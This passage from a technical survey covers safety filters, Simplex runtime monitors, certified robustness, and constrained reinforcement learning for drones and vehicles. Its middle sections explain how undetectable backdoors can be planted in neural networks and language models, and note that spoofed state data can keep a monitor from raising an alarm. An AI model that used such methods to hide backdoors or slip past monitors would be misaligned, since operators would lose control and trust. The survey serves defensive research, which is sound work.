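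One remedy, used in Rober and colleagues' aircraft shield, is to allow for every plausible state. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) applies this to the barrier condition. Suppose two rangefinders read 2 m and 3 m, and the engineers are confident that at most one is false. The filter must then choose a speed that is safe at 2 m. If the 2 m reading is false, the vehicle stops a metre early unnecessarily, so an attacker who cannot cause a collision may still prevent deliveries. If both readings are false, the guarantee fails. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends this work to machines with more complicated motion. Its guarantee starts only after several rounds of measurement and assumes that the machine is still safe at that point.

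Disturbances such as wind weaken the guarantee in a more predictable way. According to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), the machine then stays within a somewhat larger region than intended. If wind can push the example vehicle forward at up to 0.3 m/s, the condition weakens to ḣ ≥ −γh − 0.3, and with γ = 1 the vehicle may end up as much as 0.3 m past the stopping line. Engineers who know that limit can move the line back 0.3 m.

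The third assumption is that the machine can brake as hard as the rule requires. At h = 20 m, the example rule allows 20 m/s, but following the limit down from there requires braking at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. A drone that can brake at only 5 m/s² would overshoot. Using distance as h also causes a problem, because braking affects distance only by changing the speed. The rate at which the distance is shrinking at any instant does not depend on the braking at that instant, so the condition does not determine how hard the filter should brake. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this difficulty, which arises for any constraint that the controls affect only indirectly.

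For straight-line braking, engineers can solve both problems by subtracting the stopping distance, v²/(2 × 5), from h. At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 40 m, so a drone with 20 m left has a negative h. Full braking keeps the new h constant, so a drone with a non-negative h always has at least one permitted action. Such a formula is much harder to find for an aircraft that can bank, climb and turn. Ames, Xu and colleagues called the general problem an open question in 2016, and it remains difficult. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) that safety requirements can conflict with actuator limits, leaving the filter with no solution. For machines with linear equations of motion and safe regions with flat sides, they show how to calculate in advance where the filter will always have one.

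The model of motion can also be wrong, but engineers can check how closely real software follows it. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) does this for the steering and speed control in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Ishii used proof software to show that a simplified vehicle reaches its target points within a given tolerance, then checked recorded simulator runs of the real code against the proof's conditions. The code reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, so a proof with a narrower tolerance would not apply to it, even in simulation.

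### Handing over to a backup controller

Writing a good h for a complicated machine can be harder than writing a simple controller that brings it to a safe stop. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, relies on such a controller. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The learned controller normally flies the drone. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, can do little more than brake and hover. A monitor checks each action the learned controller proposes, and a switching rule determines when the backup takes over and when it hands control back.

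The proof depends on the set of recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as safe states from which the backup controller can keep the machine within that set forever. The set excludes many states that are currently safe, such as flying fast and close to a wall. The monitor must switch to the backup controller while the machine is still in a recoverable state, and since it checks only at intervals, it has to allow for the machine's movement between checks.

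Suppose a drone flies towards a building at 10 m/s, can speed up or brake at 5 m/s², and has a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds. Its stopping distance is 10 m. If a check finds the building 10.5 m away, the state is still recoverable, so a naive rule would leave the learned controller in charge. That controller could then accelerate for 0.1 seconds. At the next check the drone would be 9.5 m away and moving at 10.5 m/s, with a stopping distance of 11 m, and it would hit the building at about 4 m/s despite full braking. To prevent this, the monitor must switch to braking at any distance below 12.05 m, which covers the movement before the next check and the longer stopping distance afterwards.

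A margin can also be too large, in which case the backup controller takes over on harmless flights. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that switching rules worked out in advance need little computation during use, but become overcautious when the formulas behind them are restrictive. The alternative is to calculate during use, as the monitor in the 2022 reachability study does. It computes every position the car could reach and switches if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position another car could reach.

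The guarantee also requires the monitor and backup controller to run correctly in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes, so a crash of the operating system they share could remove the protection. Some designs therefore put them on a separate chip. *S3A* (2012) applies Simplex to tampering, specifically malware in the main controller. Its monitor watches the state of the computer as well as the physical machine, so it can react to an intrusion before the machine misbehaves.

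Switching fully to a backup controller takes control away from the pilot or policy abruptly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) makes the change gradual by combining the backup controller with a barrier function, h. The software repeatedly simulates the aircraft starting its backup manoeuvre immediately. It sets h to the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, including a margin for ending in a small region where the backup controller can hold the aircraft indefinitely. Engineers do not have to write a formula for the recoverable states, and h accounts for control limits because the simulated manoeuvre stays within them. As h approaches zero, the software blends more of the backup command into the pilot's command, from 0% to 100%.

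Flight tests of the method on a modified F-16 fighter jet covered 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, g-force and position. All the limits held, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is good evidence that the method works on a real aircraft with real actuators, but 14 scenarios are too few to show that failures are rare.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a Simplex layer around the large general-purpose AI models that developers now build into vehicles and drones. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the design.

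### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

Engineers usually don't let the monitor use learned outputs, since nobody can verify them. This makes the monitor cautious. In an earlier design for cars, Perception Simplex, the monitor uses a simple lidar method that is guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a certain height, which depends on the obstacle's distance. If the learned system misses such an obstacle, the monitor stops the car. The monitor has no information about lanes, so it may also stop the car for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane.

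In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues (2026) let the monitor use the learned system's lane detection. The monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. They prove that the earlier guarantee, which covers failures of the learned obstacle detector, still holds provided that neither lane detection nor obstacle detection feeds into the other.

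The earlier design never guaranteed safety when lane detection failed, because a car that misjudges its lanes can drift into oncoming traffic whatever its monitor does. The monitor can therefore rely on lane detection without weakening the guarantee. But it may not use a learned component that feeds the obstacle detector, such as a stage that cleans up the sensor data. The earlier design stayed safe when that stage failed, but if the detector and the monitor shared its output, one fault could make both fail. Bansal and colleagues also exclude components that take the obstacle detector's output as input, because their analysis does not cover the resulting loop.

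The tests used a driving simulator and made the learned system miss an obstacle, with ten runs for each combination of system and scenario. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car always crashed under the learned system alone and never crashed with either monitor. When it was in a neighbouring lane, no version crashed, but the car finished its route in 10% of runs with the older monitor and 70% with the new one. A second feature tells the route planner when the monitor rejects a plan, so that it can try again before the monitor brakes. In a separate simulator, this let the car finish in 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

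The guarantee assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, and does not cover simultaneous failures. If lane and obstacle detection both fail, and each fault has a 50% chance of spreading to each component that uses it, the risk of an unsafe outcome under the paper's formulas is 50% with the older monitor, 62.5% with the new one and 75% with no monitor. Tampering makes a double failure more likely than it would be by chance. In the paper's tests, one neural network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so a single doctored scene might hide an obstacle and also shift the lane markings. The monitor would then treat an obstacle straight ahead as one in the next lane.

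### Barrier functions learned from data

Engineers can write h by hand for a vehicle and a wall, but for a robot with many joints it is difficult to write a formula that excludes every dangerous state without also excluding most of the useful ones. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) surveys methods that train h from data, such as an expert's demonstrations.

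A learned h provides no guarantee until someone shows that it meets the barrier condition in every relevant state. A program called a solver can check this by searching for a state where the condition fails. If the solver finds one, the engineers add it to the training data and train again. If it proves that none exists, the guarantee holds for the model of motion that the solver used. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, explain that this often falls short because training data cover only some states, large learned systems are hard to analyze formally, and the real world may differ from the simulator. They propose monitoring the learned function while the machine is in use.

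Their method uses a version of the barrier function for machines subject to chance. This function, B, is a risk score, so higher values mean more danger, the opposite of h. B is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The main condition is that, from any safe state, the average value of B at the next step must be no higher than its current value. The chance of ever becoming unsafe is then at most the starting value of B. For example, a drone that starts at B = 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of ever becoming unsafe. If the chance were 5%, B would average at least 0.05 in the long run, but the condition prevents the average from rising above 0.02.

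### Monitoring the learned function during use

The monitor treats the condition on B as a claim to bet against. It starts each flight with an evidence score of 1, and at every step it multiplies the score by

1 + λ × (change in B)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the change is known. If λ is 5 and B rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the score grows by 10%. If B falls by the same amount, the score shrinks by 10%. The monitor bets more when B has recently been rising steadily and nothing when it has been falling.

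If the condition on B holds, these bets do not increase the score on average, so by Ville's inequality the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5% per flight, however long the flight lasts. The monitor needs only the values of B during the flight, not a model of the machine.

Cao and colleagues first tested the monitor on simulated systems with valid barrier functions. With the alarm threshold at 20, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting position was 0.9%. They then tested it on two systems whose functions a solver had shown to be invalid, one because the environment changed partway through. The monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5% from about 80% of starting positions. For a simpler monitor, which raised an alarm when B reached 20 times its starting value, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from only 18% and 24% of starting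 positions in the two systems.

They also tested a simulated robot arm, controlled by a large learned model, with faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant push on the hand. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With the monitor's alarm stopping the arm, that fell to 19, and the number of runs in which the arm completed its task fell from 12 to 10. The monitor missed some of the fastest failures, in which the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

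These results came from a setting that lowers the alarm threshold early in each run, which raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the ordinary threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. The monitor detects that the barrier function no longer fits actual conditions, which does not always mean an accident will follow. In the system whose environment changed, 47% of runs raised an alarm, but none became unsafe.

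The false-alarm limit applies to each flight separately. At 5% per flight, a fleet that makes 6,000 flights a day could have 300 false alarms daily. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the limit among the flights. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5%, the operator would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 120,000, and the monitor would take longer to detect real faults.

Like the filter, the monitor relies on the state estimate, so false position data that always looks safe would keep B low and trigger no alarm.

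## Proofs about altered inputs and training data

Shields and barrier functions need a correct estimate of the drone's surroundings, and an attacker can corrupt that estimate by altering a camera image or the data used to train the vision model. A certificate is a proof that no alteration up to a stated size would change a particular output. The main methods for producing certificates take a vote, either among a model's outputs on noisy copies of the input or among models trained on separate parts of the data. Other theorems show that inspecting a finished model cannot reveal some kinds of tampering.

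### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any image classifier into one whose answers can carry a certificate. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, no alteration smaller than R can change the answer, where

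R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

Suppose a drone's camera image shows a person, σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "person". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius R is about 0.64.

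The proof is based on the classifier that would be easiest to fool. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the original image, and an attacker who alters the image moves the whole cloud. Among all classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud "person", the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. That boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre. If the attacker moves the centre 0.3 towards it, 75% of the copies still fall on the "person" side. At 0.64 the centre reaches the boundary and the vote is tied. Every other classifier with the same p keeps at least as many votes, so the guarantee holds for networks of any size, without any knowledge of their internals. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot justify a larger radius.

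### What the radius covers

A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 levels out of 255 to a single pixel value, or of 5 levels to each of 1,000 values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If the attacker changes all of them equally, the radius covers less than half a level each. Brightening the whole picture by one level, which nobody would notice, falls outside the radius, as do a sticker on a wall and a slight turn of the camera.

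The certificate shows that the answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. If the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of an image of a person "bush", that answer also has a radius of 0.64. The drone can use the certificate without having the original image. If it calculates a radius of 0.64 around the image it received, every image within that distance gets the same answer, including the original if the attacker's change was smaller than 0.64.

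Researchers measure these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii require more noise, which hides detail, and the three classifiers correctly labeled only 67%, 57% and 44% of unaltered images, respectively. These results date from 2019, and a classifier that handles noise better would improve them, but the trade-off between radius and accuracy is inherent to the method.

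The software can only estimate p, because it cannot try every possible noise pattern. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to be 99.9% confident in each radius, which took 110 seconds per photograph. A drone flying at 10 m/s would travel more than a kilometre in that time. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, p could be slightly below 1, so the largest radius the software can certify at σ = 0.5 is about 1.9.

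Taking the vote without calculating a radius is much quicker. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the software gave no answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could alter an image until the vote is nearly even, so that the drone gets no answer and may have to abandon its delivery.

### Splitting the training data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses voting to defend against data poisoning. The method splits the training examples into k parts, trains a separate model on each part and returns the answer that gets the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so an attacker who adds new examples cannot change which parts the other examples go to. Training must also be repeatable, with the examples in a fixed order and the random numbers fixed in advance.

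Adding or removing one training example then changes one part of the data, and so at most one vote. Suppose 180 models answer "person" and 40 answer "bush". After 69 additions or removals, the worst possible result is 111 to 109, and "person" still wins. After 70 it could be 110 to 110, so the answer would depend on the rule for ties.

Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong to a different part from the original. The 180 to 40 vote therefore survives 34 altered examples rather than 69. Levine and Feizi have a variant for attackers who can change only the labels, such as a dishonest contractor hired to tag pictures. It assigns examples to parts by image alone, so changing a label affects only one part, and the vote survives 69 changed labels. Because the attacker cannot change the images, all the models can also learn general visual features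 from the full unlabelled set.

With k models, the certificate cannot exceed k/2, so a large certificate requires many models. Each model is then trained on fewer examples and makes more mistakes. In the results below, the median certificate is the number of changes against which half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Training set | Attacker can | Parts | Accuracy | Median certificate |
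|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | add or remove examples | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | add or remove examples | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | add or remove examples | 50 | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | add or remove examples | 100 | 56% | 4 |
| Small photographs (50,000) | add or remove examples | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| Small photographs | add or remove examples | 1,000 | 45% | none |
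| Small photographs | change labels | 1,000 | 89% | 392 |

On handwritten digits, the vote makes up for weak models. With the training data split into 3,000 parts, each model was trained on only about 20 digits and was right about half the time, but the vote was right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten categories, a model trained on only 50 photographs was right 23% of the time, and the vote raised that only to 45%. Training the 1,000 models for the add-or-remove test took only about five hours in total on one graphics card, but every later answer requires running all 1,000.

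These certificates apply to one test image at a time. Two images may each be certified against nine changes, but the nine changes can be different for each image. The certificates therefore do not show how many images would be misclassified under one particular attack.

The vote also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger would not work on a model trained on clean data, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). A trigger that would work on such a model is an adversarial example, and cleaning the training data would not stop it.

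### How much better a vote could do

Levine and Feizi's certificate assumes that altering a single example can change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch et al., 2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote 6 to 4. Levine and Feizi's method certifies nothing, because one changed vote makes it 5 to 5. But if changing any model's vote takes at least 30 changed labels, the result survives 29.

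On CIFAR-10, their median certificate was 219 changed labels with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000, using the same type of model. Splitting the data further therefore weakened the guarantee for models that were already resistant to changed labels. The best number of parts may differ for other models. Levine and Feizi's 1,000-part vote, with a different type of model, had a median of 392. Without any splitting, one of Mohgaonkar and colleagues' models had some answers certified against 1,000 changed labels, which is 2% of the training set.

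The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, whose training follows a simple formula. Real networks approach that behaviour as they get wider, so the certificate is approximate for them. It also covers only changed labels, not added or altered pictures.

There may be a limit to how much any method can improve on voting. The Lethal Dose Conjecture holds, roughly, that if a model needs n examples to learn the right answer for an input, a training set of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that, if the conjecture is true, splitting the training data and voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the models learn from as few examples as possible. Better learning from small data sets would then be the main way to get larger certificates. The conjecture is unproved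 in general, and a constant factor can still matter a lot in practice.

### Language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before. A certificate for the tenth token is therefore useless if the attacker can change the third. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) instead certify either that no token in the answer changes or that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful answer. The second guarantee is easier to give because many changes of wording do no harm.

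Ghitu and Wicker's largest test concerned a software agent that chooses among 150 tools. A delivery company might have such an agent read customers' messages and choose between "reschedule" and "release parcel". They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and used each part to fine-tune (train further) a copy of a language model with one billion parameters. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The median certificate was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the examples, close to the maximum of 250. Like Levine and Feizi, they count an altered example as two changes. For comparison, they cite an experiment in which attackers planted a backdoor by corrupting 0.01% of the training data.

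Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per answer, against 0.3 seconds for the original model. Enough cards working in parallel would remove the delay but not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the rest of the computation, was about six times faster, but it cut accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

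Certificates for longer text are weaker. In a second test, Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and used them to train three models with one to four billion parameters. Against nine changes to this data, a plain vote guaranteed, on average, less than one unchanged token at the start of an answer. The guarantee that an attacker could not complete a given harmful answer lasted for eight or nine tokens.

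All these results cover only fine-tuning, the last stage of training, and only for small language models. The 500 copies start from the same base model, which learned from a vast collection of text before the fine-tuning data was split. If someone poisoned that text, all 500 copies may have the same backdoor, and a unanimous vote would not rule it out. Extending the guarantee to the base model would mean training hundreds of base models, each on a small fraction of the text, and that cost is the main obstacle.

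### Backdoors that no test can find

The certificates above come from people who control the training. An operator who buys a finished vision model would have to inspect it instead, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that inspection can fail. In its setting, a dishonest supplier trains a classifier and keeps a secret key that lets them get any answer they want by slightly changing the input. Nobody without the key can tell the classifier from an honest one.

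They proved this for two levels of access. If the buyer can only submit inputs and read the answers, a supplier can hide a backdoor in any model. The design uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, and producing such an input without the signing key is as hard as forging a signature. The buyer could test the model for years without finding an input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor.

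If the buyer can read every weight, the proof covers only two simple types of network, each with one layer of random features or units. The supplier uses the agreed training data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. Telling those numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, so an audit of the data, code and finished weights would not find the tampering.

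Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, as most modern cryptography does. They show that some backdoors are undetectable, but practical scanners may still find cruder ones. They do not show that a buyer with full access would miss a backdoor in a modern deep network. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, the proof for readable weights requires the network's honest weights to follow a known random distribution. Nobody knows such a distribution for the weights of a large trained model.

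Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks with many layers. Their backdoor escapes even a buyer with unlimited computing power, because the honest and tampered models have almost the same probability distribution. The network must meet three conditions:

- The first layer compresses the input using random numbers that training never changes.
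- The remaining layers never turn a small difference into a very large one, or a large difference into a very small one.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, then, up to smaller factors, no test can beat guessing by more than about 0.1. The supplier's advantage over everyone else is roughly 2 to the power of 100. More compression makes the backdoor both harder to detect and more powerful.

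Unlike the 2022 backdoor, this one lets the supplier take any input and find a distant one to which the network gives almost the same output. A supplier might use it to make a changed picture pass as a match for the original. The new construction also fixes a weakness that Bogdanov and colleagues report in one of the 2022 constructions for readable weights, where an attacker without the key could do better than the supplier with it. In the new one, nobody without the key can efficiently find any pair of inputs nearly as good as the supplier's.

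The three conditions still exclude most networks in use, because those networks adjust their first layer during training. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for ordinary modern image classifiers that defences based on examining the weights failed to counter. The evidence for those networks is experimental, and the paper gives a proof only for an idealised case. A full proof would need a mathematical description of trained weights, which remains an open problem.

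### Backdoors planted through data alone

An attacker who can only poison the training data is in a weaker position than a dishonest supplier. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors triggered by any input that satisfies a hidden rule. The rule might accept endless different inputs, so the defender needs to recover the rule itself rather than block inputs one by one. Kaneko proved that an attacker cannot protect the rule with cryptography if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples.

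The proof supposes that 500 labelled examples are enough for training to install the rule. A defender with 500 examples of their own can then run the same training procedure and get an equally accurate detector of triggers. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's training cannot learn it either, and the backdoor does not work. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the hidden rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

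The theorem does not cover the undetectable backdoors of 2022 and 2026, because those hide in the weights or the random numbers. It also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised to differ from those on which the backdoor must later work. It assumes that the defender already has enough correctly labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs. A drone operator might have them after an investigation into several attacks, but would probably have none before the first. The theorem also provides no way to detect that a backdoor exists.

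### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to hand-washing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none. Their method relies on a backdoored model being right on most ordinary inputs, since the buyer would otherwise reject it.

In the simplest case, the correct answer is proportional to the input, as a drone's energy use might be proportional to the distance it flies. The operator wants the answer for an input x but suspects that someone has tampered with x. The operator picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The attacker prepared neither of these inputs, so both answers are probably right. If the model is wrong on 1% of such random inputs, the result is wrong at most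 2% of the time, and repeating the process with new values of r and taking the median makes errors rarer still.

The full method has to choose questions that resemble ordinary inputs, and its guarantee depends on the structure of the true answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove the guarantee when those answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees. Nobody has shown that the answers to "is there a person in this picture?" fit any of these forms, so the theorem does not yet apply to a drone that detects people with its camera.

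The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors examined three other remedies:

- **Proof of honest training.** The supplier proves that it ran the agreed algorithm, using random numbers that the buyer can trust. This blocks the backdoors hidden in the random numbers, but the proof takes much more computing than the training. It also does not help a buyer who relies on the supplier to design the training.
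- **Further training.** The buyer trains the model a little more in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive this.
- **Added noise.** The buyer runs the model on noisy copies of each input, as in randomized smoothing. This works if the buyer knows how large the attacker's changes can be. A supplier who knows what noise to expect can design around it.

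Noise is also weak against a dishonest supplier, who can make the model wrong on every input near a chosen one, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note. Smoothing would then return the wrong answer with a valid certificate that the answer is stable.

Another defence is to detect the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model this as a game in which the attacker changes a model on a small share of inputs, including the trigger. The defender then receives one input and must decide whether it is the trigger. To do this, the defender trains new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers and flags the input if most of them disagree with the suspect model on it. Small samples are likely to miss the few inputs that the attacker changed, so the new models learn the original behaviour.

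With unlimited computing power, the defence works if the attacker changed few enough inputs relative to the complexity of the type of model. With realistic computing power, it works for types of model that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the broadest type, which includes every program of moderate size. The trigger in the game must also be random, because the defender could do no better than chance if the attacker chose both the trigger and an original model to suit it.

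### Safe systems that no verifier can certify

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that any fixed verifier must leave some safe behaviour uncertified. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A record of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

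Hasan considers records of single decisions, each containing the situation, the system's action and the safety rule. The theorem states that, for large enough n, a sound proof system cannot prove that any particular record both obeys the rule and has complexity above n. Suppose it could do so for n = 1,000,000. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then print its record. That program might be a few thousand bits long, so the record's complexity would be far below a million, which contradicts the proof.

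The theorem does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all safe records of high complexity. The proof system cannot prove that a record is both safe and highly complex, but the difficulty lies in proving the complexity. For example, if a drone must stay below 120 metres, a program can certify any record that obeys the rule, even one with a million irregular heights, by comparing each height with 120. Hasan's practical advice to attach a proof to each decision is sound engineering whether or not the conclusion holds.

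Computer science has an established limit of this kind. When programs may run forever, any verifier that never certifies an unsafe program must fail to certify some safe ones. Suppose a verifier certified every program that never issues a forbidden command, and no others. One could then determine whether any program is safe by running it while searching for its certificate, since either the forbidden command or the certificate would eventually appear. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem in the 1930s implies that no procedure can do this for every program.

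That limit applies to verifiers that must handle every possible program. Engineers building a drone can choose a design they know how to verify. For example, the calculation behind an absolute shield always finishes because its environment model has a finite number of states.

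## Experiments on enforcing constraints

Engineers often lack an environment model good enough to prove that a policy will respect a safety constraint. They can still train the policy to respect it, but then only experiments can show how well the training worked. Most of this research uses the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one or more costs added. For a delivery drone, the cost could be 1 for every second spent within ten metres of a person. Training looks for the policy π with the largest average reward V(π) among those whose average total cost C(π) is no higher than a limit d.

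### Putting a price on violations

The most common way to solve this problem uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price. Each unit of cost takes λ points off the reward, and after each round of training the software updates the price:

λ ← λ + α(C(π) − d)

Here α is a small step size, and λ never falls below zero. λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it, so nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance.

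Suppose a route over a playground earns 60 points and spends 10 seconds near people, while a route along a canal earns 56 points and spends none. The limit is an average of 5 seconds. With a penalty of λ points per second, the playground route is worth 60 − 10λ, so the routes tie at λ = 0.4. When λ is lower, the best policy always flies over the playground and breaks the limit. When λ is higher, it always follows the canal and gives up more reward than the limit requires. With a step size of α = 0.02, each round over the playground raises λ by 0.1 and each round along the canal lowers it by 0.1, so training can keep switching between the routes.

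The best policy within the limit picks a route at random, with equal odds, for an average reward of 58 and an average cost of 5. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the optimal policy in such problems may have to be random. This policy still flies over the playground on half of its flights, because the limit applies only to the average cost.

At each update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) uses recent experience to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect reward and the constrained quantity. It then makes the small change with the highest estimated reward that it expects to stay within the limit, rather than gradually adjusting a penalty weight. Because these are estimates, the policy can still drift over the limit.

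### What an average hides

Much of this research limits the average cost to 25 per episode, where an episode is one run of the task. A policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 250 in one meets that limit exactly.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports 1,200 test episodes in which a simulated car, trained by a standard Lagrangian method with a cost limit of 25, had to reach a target. The car stayed within the limit in 79% of episodes, but its cost exceeded 100 in 13% of them, and the average was 36. Someone who watched only a few typical runs would have thought the car safer than it was. Adding signals from a model that interprets images made no detectable difference.

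One remedy, used in *SB-TRPO* (2025), is to set the limit at zero, which amounts to requiring that the constraint always hold. Training may not reach that target, so the paper also reports the probability that an episode is safe.

### Benchmarks and the newest results

Researchers compare these methods on shared sets of simulated tasks. An early set, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), was intended to measure progress towards systems that respect constraints while they are still learning. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state the problem. Many newer comparisons use Safety Gym's successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In its navigation tasks, a simulated robot with distance sensors must do a job while avoiding hazards. In its velocity tasks, as *CAPSULE*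 (2026) describes them, robots earn more reward for moving faster but incur a cost whenever they exceed a speed limit.

Training methods still do not reliably keep systems within the limits. In *SteinGate*'s (2026) comparisons, Lagrangian methods exceeded the cost limit for long stretches of training. CPO and the related RCPO earned fairly high rewards but stayed close to or above the limit, and PCPO also exceeded it noticeably. The paper's own method followed the limit closely and earned competitive rewards. Its developers had an interest in that result, but the independent comparison in the next part of this section found similar weaknesses in CPO and a Lagrangian method.

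Violations during training matter most when a machine learns in the real world, since a drone that ends up safe may have hit several people while learning. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, therefore measures the average overshoot across all of training, as a fraction of the limit. For a drone with a limit of 5 seconds near people, a score of 0.5 would mean an average overshoot of 2.5 seconds per flight. The benchmark also scores how early in training a method reaches a high reward, which ranks the methods differently than final reward does.

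An agent can stay within a safety limit without losing much reward. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first checks which methods meet the cost limit of 25, then compares their rewards. Across eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, its two methods had much lower costs than unconstrained training and earned competitive rewards.

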